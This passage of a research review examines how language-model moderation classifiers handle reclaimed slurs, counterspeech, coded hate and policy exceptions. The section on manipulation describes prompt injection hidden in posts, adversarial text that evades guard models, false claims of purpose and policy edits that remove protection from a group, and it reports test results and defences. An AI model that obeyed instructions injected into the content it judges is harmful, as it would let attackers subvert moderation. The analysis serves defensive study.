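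Four of the systems are built for moderation: ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, and WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI. Four are general models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, and WildLlama. The ninth is Perspective API, an older toxicity-scoring service that Google is retiring.

The labels come from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026). Six annotators labeled uses of the n-word, six the f-word and nine the b-word, and all belonged to the community that the slur targets. They were instructed to assume that the author was also a member, and then chose whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither.

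Chance and Chang counted the answers "pride" and "camaraderie" as reclaimed and "neither" as derogatory, and took the majority label for each post. This mislabels some posts, because a word can be neither reclaimed nor derogatory. In one post the f-word means cigarettes, as it does in British slang, and in some others the b-word refers to an actual dog. If most annotators correctly answered "neither" for these posts, the posts would have counted as derogatory.

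The general models and Omni-Moderation had to label each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. The other moderation systems can't assign those labels, so Chance and Chang treated a flag as "derogatory" and no flag as "reclaimed".

### Agreement close to chance

Annotators labelled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of empty success. If *a* is the share of posts on which two sets of labels agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then:

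*κ* = (*a* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

Suppose a system labels half the posts reclaimed. By chance it would agree with the annotators on 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.41, or 50% of posts. If it actually agrees on 60%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.20. A system that always answers "reclaimed" agrees on 59% of posts, which is also its expected agreement by chance, so its kappa is 0.

The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system's kappa was below zero, and the highest, Llama 3.1's, was 0.04.

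Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat 59% accuracy, and only when the prompt included definitions. The Omni-Moderation result is hard to interpret because that service normally returns scores for categories of harm, and Chance and Chang explain only that it produced written labels through an "integrated configuration".

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, for an accuracy of 37%. AllenAI designed it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, and these posts weren't requests. A platform that used WildGuard to moderate posts couldn't write an exception for reclaimed speech, because the model doesn't take a custom policy.

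Adding definitions to the prompt brought GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' judgments but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse. Unlike the basic prompt, the prompt with definitions also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had done. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this information about the author, and the audit can't separate its effect from that of the definitions.

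Chance and Chang also compared the models' written explanations. When the prompt included definitions, the explanations for all three slurs converged on words such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". Even explanations of derogatory verdicts used the prompt's word "reclamatory". Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the definitions gave the models a vocabulary but no way to tell reclamatory uses from derogatory ones. The vocabulary alone is weak evidence, since a model explaining why a slur is *not* reclamatory would naturally use the word too.

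### How much the annotators agreed with one another

The annotators disagreed a lot about these posts, which limits how well any system could match them. The table shows their agreement in Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it works for any number of annotators.

| Question | B-word | F-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed? | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
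| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Should a model report the post, if the author is a member? | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Should a model report the post, if the author is an outsider? | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

The first row shows agreement on the two-way label that Chance and Chang used to judge the systems. For the n-word, the annotators agreed no more than they would have by chance, so six other annotators could have produced a different majority label for many posts.

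Rules that are easier to apply produce much higher agreement. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had two team members judge 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its policy, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.81.

Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. Results are worst for the n-word, but its labels are also the least reliable. The systems may be worse at recognising reclaimed uses of the n-word, or the labels may be too inconsistent for any system to match, and the audit can't show how much each contributes.

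Chance and colleagues argue that the disagreement isn't noise, because people in the same community have different histories with a word and judge its use differently. This seems right, and it's a problem for policy authors, because a rule that permits "reclaimed slurs" assumes that a careful reader could identify them. The annotators agreed somewhat more on whether a slur was derogatory, so a rule based on that question might produce more consistent verdicts.

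### One sentence added to ShieldGemma's policy

The audit's ShieldGemma test is the closest to real policy-as-prompt moderation because Chance and Chang changed the policy itself. The default hate speech guideline prohibits racial slurs. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

The positive class for F1 here is "reclaimed". Recall is the share of reclaimed posts that ShieldGemma allowed, and precision is the share of allowed posts that the annotators had labelled reclaimed.

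The rise in F1 doesn't show that ShieldGemma learned to recognise reclaimed slurs from the added sentence. The average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A general drop can raise F1 by itself if it moves reclaimed posts below the 0.5 threshold while derogatory posts stay above it.

| Invented post | Probability before | Probability after |
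|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slur | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Derogatory slur | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Before the change, the classifier flags both posts, so it finds no reclaimed posts and its F1 is 0. Afterwards it allows both, which gives a recall of 1, a precision of one half and an F1 of 0.67. The gap between the two posts' scores hasn't changed, and the derogatory post now stays up. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would have had the same effect without any change to the policy.

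ShieldGemma's scores didn't fall equally for reclaimed and derogatory posts, so it may have become slightly better at telling them apart. For the n-word, the drops were nearly the same (0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones). For the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones (0.05 against 0.02). Any useful distinction therefore presumably comes mostly from posts containing the f-word.

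A system that never flags anything, and so labels every post "reclaimed", would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.74. The amended ShieldGemma still flagged enough reclaimed posts to score lower, with an F1 of 0.64.

A platform that adds an exception for reclaimed slurs can check whether the exception does more than make the classifier lenient. It can run the old policy with a higher removal threshold, set so that as many reclaimed posts stay up as under the new policy, and compare how many derogatory posts stay up under each. If fewer stay up under the new policy, the exception is helping the classifier distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses. If the numbers are similar, raising the threshold would have had the same effect.

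### Llama Guard's untested exception

Chance and Chang write that only systems with a policy in the prompt can be steered, and they count Llama Guard 3 among those that can't. They ran it once, with its standard categories, and it flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates, nearly always under its hate category.

However, Meta documents how developers can edit Llama Guard's category descriptions. The audit therefore leaves open whether Llama Guard 3 would respond if its hate category included a sentence permitting reclaimed slurs, the same kind of amendment that Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma. It may not, since the training for the original Llama Guard varied which categories were present but not their descriptions.

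The closest evidence is from the Bluesky study, in which Llama Guard reached an F1 of 0.14 on 1,000 random posts, compared with 0.44 for its base model. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the policy can't steer it. But that policy covers everything from nudity to threats, so a single exception for reclaimed slurs might still have some effect.

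The audit has other limits. Most of the models it tested date from 2024, and they do not include gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE. It also treats every flag as a judgment of "derogatory", so if a post contains both a reclaimed slur and a threat, the audit would count a correct flag as an error. The corpus includes annotators' answers on whether a model should report each post as hate speech, and these would have been a fairer comparison for systems that only flag content.

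### Slurs in positive sentences

A larger study from the University of Pennsylvania shows how much the choice of model matters when the platform gives no rule about slurs. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million English sentences from templates that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a phrase. Most of the phrases were hateful, but about 319,000 sentences were positive and 60,000 neutral. They ran the sentences through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Perspective API, and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral.

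Some of the positive sentences used slurs, in the form "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude seems to have treated the slur as hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence, and OpenAI's service seems to have given more weight to the positive sentiment.

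Neither result is clearly wrong. Fasching and Lelkes call these sentences implicit hate speech. A policy that bans slurs in every context would forbid them, but one that allows friendly or reclaimed uses might permit some. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so the study measures the models' trained priors, not their ability to follow a policy. A platform that wants to permit reclaimed slurs would have to overcome a much stronger prior with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with OpenAI's service.

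The systems also disagreed about praise for extremists. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02 and 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes discuss the high scores as false positives because the sentences contain no hostile language. But under a policy that forbids praising violent extremist groups, praising the Klan is a violation, and OpenAI's low score would be wrong.

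The templates are much simpler than real posts, and the study has no human judgements to compare with the scores. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the team is now collecting such judgements.

### Counterspeech

Counterspeech causes similar errors because it often repeats the words it condemns. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used about five million queries to audit five commercial moderation services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The services flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs. They also missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

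Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. This would explain why they wrongly flagged replies that defend a group, since those replies usually name it, and why they missed coded attacks that may not name the group.

These services apply their makers' standards, so the audit doesn't show how a written exception for counterspeech would affect the results. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) comes closer to testing this because it gave language models different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, the models had the most trouble with counterspeech such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

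A definition of hate speech may not specify how to treat quotations, so a more specific rule about them might work better. LEDGER's playbook has such a rule, but other rules produced most of its drop in false positives on HateXplain posts about protected groups.

When Zhang and colleagues added exceptions and conditions to their policies, exception rules became the largest source of errors for most models. Under the simpler policies, most errors had come from rules that the conversation clearly followed or broke.

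### News, research and fiction

Majumdar and colleagues included a test of ordinary news and research posts, sampling 1,000 from 194 verified Bluesky accounts belonging to news outlets, universities, scientific bodies, governments and non-governmental organisations. Human annotators found no violations. Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, given Bluesky's labels, principles and detailed rules, also flagged none of the posts.

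This is reassuring for routine posts from established organisations, but it isn't strong evidence about exception clauses. Most posts in a random sample of this kind will be harmless under any policy, and few are likely to quote a slur or show an extremist's statement. The sample could also miss a small error rate on routine posts. If a model wrongly flagged 0.3% of them, a sample of 1,000 would contain no errors about one time in 20. At that rate, the model would wrongly flag about 2,500 of the 844,000 posts that the researchers collected from the same accounts.

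The same models did make mistakes on random posts from Bluesky users, so organisations' posts are evidently easier to classify. Of the random posts, 2.7% broke the rules. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged roughly 15 of the about 970 permitted posts and GPT-5.6 roughly 35.

More detailed policies reduced overflagging. The models flagged the largest share of posts when given only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's labels, and adding detailed rules with exceptions roughly halved that share. But models given the same policy could still apply a rule and its exception differently. Gemma 4 labelled some posts "rude" and tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 classified many of them as safe and tended to cite the exceptions.

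A harder test would use content that is forbidden unless it has a journalistic purpose. One policy in *PolicyShiftGuard*, written for a news archive, blocks terrorist and hate symbols unless they appear in news or historical records, while another policy in the benchmark always blocks them. A press photograph of a rally with extremist flags should therefore pass under the first policy and fail under the second. But a supporter could have taken an almost identical picture, and the image alone might not show who took it or why.

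Longer texts contain more clues, but these don't always prevent errors. In the Manchester study of web documents, two models marked several news articles about extremism as extremist.

There is even less evidence on research and fiction. The Christchurch Call Foundation's test included exceptions for research and art, but had only 14 items across all its exceptions. No published test appears to measure how accurately a policy-as-prompt classifier applies an exception for fiction or research to hate speech.

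One post in the reclaimed slur corpus paraphrases a lyric by the rapper Noname that contains the n-word. Perspective API scored the post much higher than the annotators' answers supported. A reader who knows the song would recognise the lyric, but nothing in the post identifies it as a quotation.

### When the text does not identify the speaker

However capable a model is, it can't apply some policy exceptions from the text alone. Suppose 100 people post "Happy birthday to my favourite", followed by the f-slur. Seventy are gay people writing to friends, and 30 are outsiders mocking someone. The policy permits only the first use, but a classifier that receives only the sentence can't distinguish the two. If it permits all the posts, it is wrong about 30, and if it flags them all, it is wrong about 70.

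More generally, if the policy permits a share *q* of the posts with identical wording, the highest accuracy a classifier can reach on them from the text alone is:

max(*q*, 1 − *q*)

A clearer definition or a larger model might help a classifier reach this limit, but only information that distinguishes the two groups of speakers can raise it.

Chance and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with the share of annotators who would want each post reported, first if the author was a member of the community and then if the author was an outsider. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 for a member and 0.14 for an outsider, so the scores were closer to annotators' judgments of posts by outsiders. But the two gaps were almost equal for the f-word, and for the b-word the scores were slightly closer to judgments of posts by members.

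An author's biography can supply some of the information missing from a post. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe a competition they organised to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English. One task supplied only the post, and the other added the author's biography for the Italian and Spanish posts. For example, one Spanish author's biography lists a slur for lesbians among the things people call the author, which makes it more likely that the same slur in their post is meant in a friendly way.

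Annotators agreed more in the languages with biographies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The posts and annotators also differed between languages, so the biographies may not explain the higher agreement.

The instructions given to annotators also seem to matter. Only 9% of the competition's English posts were labeled as reclaimed, compared with 59% in the UCLA audit. UCLA annotators were told to assume that the author was a member of the group, while Ferrando and colleagues asked whether a term was used in a reclaimed way, without that instruction. The posts were also selected differently, but the UCLA instruction probably raised the share. A classifier tuned to the UCLA labels might therefore be too lenient on a platform where many authors are outsiders.

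For the competition, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*) trained a model to estimate from posts and biographies how likely an author was to be LGBTQ+, then used that estimate to judge the slur. They warn that their system isn't meant for identifying or exposing anyone's LGBTQ+ identity. But a platform that used this method would make such estimates about its users, some of whom may have kept their identity private. If the model wrongly rated a gay user as unlikely to be LGBTQ+, the platform could also remove their post.

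Verified status is less intrusive for journalism. The platform could tell the classifier that an account belongs to a news organisation, and the policy could state what such an account may quote. This would help large outlets more than freelancers or people filming events in their own neighbourhood. Verification also shows only who is speaking. A news organisation can publish hateful opinions as well as report them, and members of a community can use a slur to insult one another.

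Policy writers can avoid some of these problems by basing an exception on features of the text. Annotators' decisions to report a post depended partly on whether the slur was directed at the post's author. A rule that permits slurs people apply to themselves needs no information about their identity beyond what they have written, but it would leave out many reclaimed uses, including the birthday message.

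Chance and Chang recommend sending content to human reviewers when its meaning depends on who is speaking. This helps only if the reviewers can see the account or the conversation, because a reviewer who sees only the text has the same information as the classifier.

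## Tests of manipulation by users and by policy authors

A user can cause a classifier to reach the wrong verdict by disguising what a post means, so that readers understand it but the classifier misses it, or by putting instructions to the model inside the post, a technique known as prompt injection. A policy author can write rules that silence one group or leave it without protection. The classifier's accuracy score won't reveal this abuse, because it measures how well the classifier applies the rules it was given.

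### Hostility without hostile words

*SoftHateBench* starts from 4,745 hateful posts in existing datasets. A language model restated the view behind each post in three more guarded ways, first as a reasoned argument, then with a coded name for the targeted group, then as an insinuation. For some of the models, the table shows the share of posts they recognised as hateful.

| Model | Open hostility | Reasoned argument | Coded group name | Insinuation |
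|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| Average of all 12 models | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

The models are probably a little better than these scores suggest. Three annotators checked a sample and accepted only 64% of the insinuations as valid examples of veiled hate, so a careful reader wouldn't flag some of these posts either. The test also includes no permitted posts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. Qwen3Guard may have jumped to 70.8% because it decodes group names well, or just because it flags vague references to groups.

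In a further test, the researchers added the unstated premise to each post. Qwen3-4B then recognised 92.4% of the insinuations, up from 23.0%. The researchers conclude that models fail because they don't reconstruct the missing reasoning. But the premise is often an open accusation, for example that a group harms the community, so the model may have recognised only the accusation.

A policy could tell the model to work out a post's implied conclusion before judging it, but the model might then flag ordinary political argument. The models had the most trouble with hostility about politics and social class, where posts often read like policy proposals.

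### Whether a list of coded terms helps

Some users disguise hate speech with code words that only insiders understand. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes French forums where "Swedes" is a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o mini misread a post about "teachers and Swedes" as a comparison of prices, and a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake. An entry in the policy could explain the code to the classifier.

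The entry has to explain the word as well as list it, because coded words usually keep their ordinary meanings. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) compiles 19 such English words, including "snowflake", which together have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. A rule that banned the words outright would catch a lot of harmless posts.

*IYKYK* gives some idea of how much explanation helps. It tested whether models could tell if particular words belonged to the in-group language of an incel forum or of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The full instructions named the forum and its ideology and gave examples. They raised the best model's F1 by about 10 points over a bare definition of in-group language, to 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront. When the prompt also included posts containing the word, recall generally rose but precision fell.

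Such posts were more useful for working out what a word meant. With ten of them, Llama 3.3 defined 90.3% of the incel terms correctly, compared with 44.7% without context. But knowing a word's meaning doesn't settle whether a post breaks a rule, since members of these forums also use their slang to discuss harmless subjects.

*From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of Reddit slang, found that models had particular difficulty checking a comment against a community's whole glossary. A platform could search each post for listed terms and give the model only the matching definitions, but a simple search would miss altered spellings. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports that a language model combined with curated vocabularies detected hate speech in Greek, English and French better than the model alone, though the combined system tended to flag borderline expressions.

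Another option is to describe the methods of disguise instead of the words. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sorted these methods into 11 classes, including altered spelling, similar sounds and ordinary words with new meanings. They put the list in the prompt and asked models to find coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They also tried four earlier lists. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

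| List in the prompt | Accuracy | Posts with altered spelling found | Posts with reassigned words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 79.5% | 56.2% |
| Least accurate earlier list | 76.6% | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Most accurate earlier list | 80.5% | 92.1% | 60.2% |
| All 11 classes | 84.3% | 94.0% | 71.1% |

Two of the earlier lists did worse than using no list. Firoozfar and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in what the lists cover. Gaps can't be the whole explanation, because their own list still beat every earlier one with any single class removed.

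None of this shows whether a post is hateful. People also use coded words to keep platforms from hiding their posts about sensitive subjects, and Firoozfar and colleagues warn against removing content on this basis. The full list also lowered GPT-5.4's precision in identifying coded words, from 79% with no list to 71%.

A current list of terms therefore seems worth including if it is short, explains each term and leaves the verdict to the rest of the policy. Even without a list, users can disguise a message only to a point. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) points out that most readers no longer understand a message once it is altered beyond a certain level. This limits propaganda for a wide audience more than messages between people who share a code.

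### Instructions inside a post

Prompt injection is possible because a language model takes in both the policy and the post as text, and either can influence its output. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cited in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), distinguishes this from some other injection attacks, where the software that runs the program can enforce the boundary between instructions and data. A language model has no equivalent mechanism. *PromptSleuth* (2025) describes an attacker who gets a spam filter to classify malicious messages as safe. Moderation has the same weakness, because the people with a reason to mislead the classifier write the text it judges.

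OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to prioritize the system message over the developer's message, and the developer's message over the user's. To test this, OpenAI gave the models conflicting messages. In the injection test, the system message forbade a certain phrase unless the user met a secret condition, and the user's message tried to get the model to say it anyway. Other tests covered further forbidden phrases, passwords and the text of the system message. A score of 1 means the model always obeyed the higher-ranking message.

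| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Forbidden phrase, system rule | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Forbidden phrase, developer rule | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Password, system rule | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
| Password, developer rule | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
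| Secrecy of the system message | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

The smaller safeguard model followed the injected instruction almost half the time, compared with about 36% for its base model. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguard models tend to do worse than their base models and says that more research is needed to understand why. However, the results varied by test. Both safeguard models were clearly worse than their base models at withholding a phrase but about as good at keeping a password secret, and the larger one was much better at protecting its system message.

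These were chat tests, and none asked a model to judge a post under a policy when the post was written to change the verdict. They therefore suggest a weakness in classification but don't measure it. The phrase tests are probably the closest to this case, since someone who injects instructions into a post also wants a particular output. But a model applying a policy might treat the same instruction as part of the evidence.

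CoPE-B can't rely on giving some messages priority over others, because its standard format puts the policy and the post in a single user message, separated only by headings. The model answers with a single digit, which limits what an attacker can make it output, but the attacker only needs to change that digit. Zentropi's model page gives no results for injected instructions.

There is more direct evidence for other guard models. Kang and colleagues took violating examples that five leading guard models had all flagged and added text optimised to mislead the models. WildGuard then missed 19.8% of the examples, and the largest Granite Guardian model tested missed 92.8%.

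### False claims of purpose

A user can also exploit an exception clause without giving the model any instructions. If a policy permits extremist material for research or news, someone who wants to spread it can claim to be a researcher or reporter, and the model usually can't check the claim. Zhang and colleagues found that models apply exceptions too readily, based on a single phrase, which suggests that such claims could sometimes work.

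Defences against prompt injection don't help much against false claims because, as *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) explains, they look for instructions. The paper also cites an experiment in which comments falsely stating that someone had already audited a piece of code didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. But a code reviewer can inspect the code, whereas a post often contains nothing that would confirm or refute its author's claimed purpose.

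Whether a post containing a symbol used by hate groups is allowed can depend on how the post presents it. In June 2025 the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on three Instagram posts with such symbols, all of which also have other meanings. One post showed drawings of the Odal rune, with a caption about its early history. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) notes that the caption left out the rune's use by Nazis and neo-Nazis. The Oversight Board's *More Transparency Needed Over Banned Symbols Linked to Hate Groups* nevertheless found the description seemingly neutral and agreed that the post should stay up. The ruling doesn't suggest that this user was insincere, but an insincere user could publish the same drawings and caption, and a classifier given only the post would have to permit both.

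Policy authors can make false claims about a post's purpose less useful by requiring the post itself to do what the exception describes. A rule might permit propaganda only if the post analyses or condemns it, and state that a declared purpose is not enough. Such a rule would wrongly remove some material that real researchers share without comment.

### Rules that leave a group unprotected

A model that follows any policy will also follow a discriminatory one. Contradictory example training teaches CoPE to change its verdict when a protected group is removed from the policy. Honest policy authors need this ability, but an author who wants to let users attack that group can also exploit it.

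Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of edit in *Classification is a RAG problem*. Their system, from the company Contextual AI, retrieves the relevant parts of a policy and gives them to a language model. They added Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture whose members identify with animal characters) to its protected list, then removed these groups one at a time. The table shows the share of attacks on each group that the system flagged.

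| Policy | Attacks on Trump voters | Attacks on furries | Attacks on homeless people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three protected | 94.1% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Trump voters removed | Now permitted | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Furries removed | 86.4% | Now permitted | 98.6% |
| Homeless people removed | 85.0% | 98.0% | Now permitted |

The system almost always followed the edits. For each removed group, it allowed between 97% and 99% of the 460 test sentences, 354 of which were attacks. Removing furries or homeless people from the list also had the unintended effect of making the system miss more attacks on Trump voters.

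Hate speech policies often leave these three groups out, and the test sentences came from simple templates. Willats and colleagues didn't test removing a race or religion from the policy. Models might be less likely to follow that change because of their training, since Llama changed its answers least often on hate speech in the eBay study. This would be an unintended safeguard against manipulation, but it would also obstruct policy authors who have good reasons for a narrow rule.

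The same flexibility lets a platform protect people whom standard classifiers overlook. With all three groups on the list, the system had an F1 of 0.972 on the new sentences, compared with 0.420 for Llama Guard 3's hate category with default settings. A forum for homeless people could protect its members without waiting for Meta to change a model. Zentropi argues similarly for custom policies, telling users that "you are not stuck with anybody else's definitions, including ours".

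This is a good argument for letting platforms write their own rules. A fixed taxonomy doesn't avoid discrimination either, because any unfair judgement in it affects every platform that uses the model. But the argument is weaker when the policy author is a government or a dominant platform, whose users can't easily go elsewhere. Changing a few words in a policy that detects recruitment posts for a violent group could make it detect supporters of a peaceful opposition party.

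Zentropi discourages using CoPE-B for surveillance or for high-stakes moderation decisions without human review. It has little power to prevent either, because the licence permits broad use and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately.

An unfair rule may also be hard to spot by reading the policy. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy to permit reclaimed slurs, the scores for derogatory posts fell too. A more reliable check is to run the same sentences through the classifier with different group names and compare how often it flags them. The policy author should then have to justify any large difference.

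### Defences

A developer can separate the post from the instructions by marking it as untrusted text that the model should judge but not obey. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that one such method, spotlighting, cut the success rate of injection attacks from over 50% to below 2% in its developers' tests. An attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it, so the marks should vary.

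Software can also clean up the text before a model classifies it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) addresses a similar problem, since grant applicants write the documents that a model scores. Its system converts each application to a standard form, which leaves fewer places to hide instructions, and records apparent injection attempts as part of the evaluation.

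Another model can screen posts for injected instructions before the main classifier processes them. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a language model to find and remove text that conflicts with the intended task. In moderation, this could delete the violation before the main classifier receives it, because a call to violence is also an instruction, although it is addressed to readers and not the model. Screening models can also flag harmless text that resembles an attack, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) calls "over-defense". For example, they could flag a post about computer security. It is therefore safer to treat a suspected injection as a reason for human review than as proof of a violation.

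**Human review.** A person won't obey instructions meant for a model, but can still miss an unfamiliar coded term or believe a false claim, so reviewers need the glossary too. Their time is limited, so a platform has to choose which posts they see. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) sorts implicit hate speech by whether the difficulty comes from the surface meaning, a hidden target or missing context, and sends each kind to a different automated process. A platform could use the same categories to send posts that lack context to human reviewers.

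Human review of single posts won't reveal an unfair policy if the reviewers apply that policy themselves. A platform can store the exact policy, model version and threshold behind each verdict, along with who changed the policy and why. An auditor could then run a fixed set of posts under the old and new versions and compare the verdicts. In the experiment by Willats and colleagues, this comparison would have exposed both the loss of protection for the removed group and the unplanned drop for Trump voters.

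Lists that feed into a policy need similar records. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta adopt a clear process for adding symbols to its banned list, audit the list regularly and publish an explanation of how it works. It also asked for a system to detect when a symbol leads to the removal of many permitted posts. Meta replied that it would assess whether a clearer process was feasible and keep using its existing system for detecting false positives. Logs and audits restrain a policy author only if someone else can inspect them, and a government that uses a classifier to find its critics is unlikely to allow inspection.

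## Evidence from platforms that use these classifiers

OpenAI and Meta have both described how they use language models to enforce their policies, but neither description includes an error rate for hate speech or violent extremism. The descriptions cover cost and training in more detail than accuracy.

### OpenAI's two-stage pipeline

OpenAI uses its internal model, Safety Reasoner, largely to check what its own products generate. For images and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses two stages. A small, fast classifier selects the content in the domain, then Safety Reasoner compares it with a detailed taxonomy to determine how the product should respond. OpenAI favours high recall in the first stage, even though the classifier then passes on a lot of harmless content.

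When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies, uses a lot of computing power to apply them, and adjusts them as it learns about the actual risks. Safety reasoning reached 16% of total computing power in some launches, but this is probably a peak rather than the normal share. The figure is also a poor guide to a social network's costs, because OpenAI's total presumably includes the computing that generates answers and images, whereas users write a social network's posts.

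The first stage limits what the whole pipeline can find. If it passes on a share *r*₁ of the violating posts, and the second stage flags a share *r*₂ of those, then:

final recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

Suppose a platform uses a two-stage classifier and receives 10 million posts a day, of which 50,000 violate its hate speech policy. The first stage generates one token per post. The second is a reasoning model that averages 500 tokens per post and has 87% recall, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in Zentropi's hate speech test.

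| First stage | Posts sent to the reasoning model | Tokens generated per day | Violations found | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 | 5,000 million | 43,500 | 87% |
| 99% recall, 20% false positive rate | 2,039,500 | 1,030 million | 43,065 | 86% |
| 90% recall, 5% false positive rate | 542,500 | 281 million | 39,150 | 78% |
| 60% recall, 1% false positive rate | 129,500 | 75 million | 26,100 | 52% |

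A very cautious first stage cuts token use by about four fifths and misses only 435 violations a day. With the least sensitive first stage, even a perfect reasoning model couldn't raise final recall above 60%.

The real numbers would differ somewhat. The violating posts that a fast classifier passes on are probably the more obvious ones, so the reasoning model might find more than 87% of them. The permitted posts that the classifier passes on tend to resemble hate speech, so the reasoning model would probably flag a larger share of them than of ordinary posts. The token counts also exclude the policy text, which the model has to read on every run.

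User reports can also act as a first stage. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, Meta moved in January 2025 from proactive enforcement against hateful content towards relying on user reports. If users report a tenth of the violating posts, a classifier that judges only reported posts can't find more than a tenth, however well it applies the policy. If everyone in a group agrees with a hateful post, it may never be reported.

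### Meta's reinforcement learning study

In their December 2025 study, Liu and colleagues trained open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three moderation tasks drawn from Meta's production data. The example prompt contains the post, the account details, and a series of policy questions that the model has to answer before it gives a final verdict.

The study compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers in labelled examples, with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI also used for Safety Reasoner. In Meta's version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. How strongly each answer *i* counts depends on how its reward *R*ᵢ compares with those of the rest of the group:

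*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) ÷ (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, *μ* and *σ* are both 0.5. The right answers then score about +1 and the wrong ones about −1. If all four are right, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that example.

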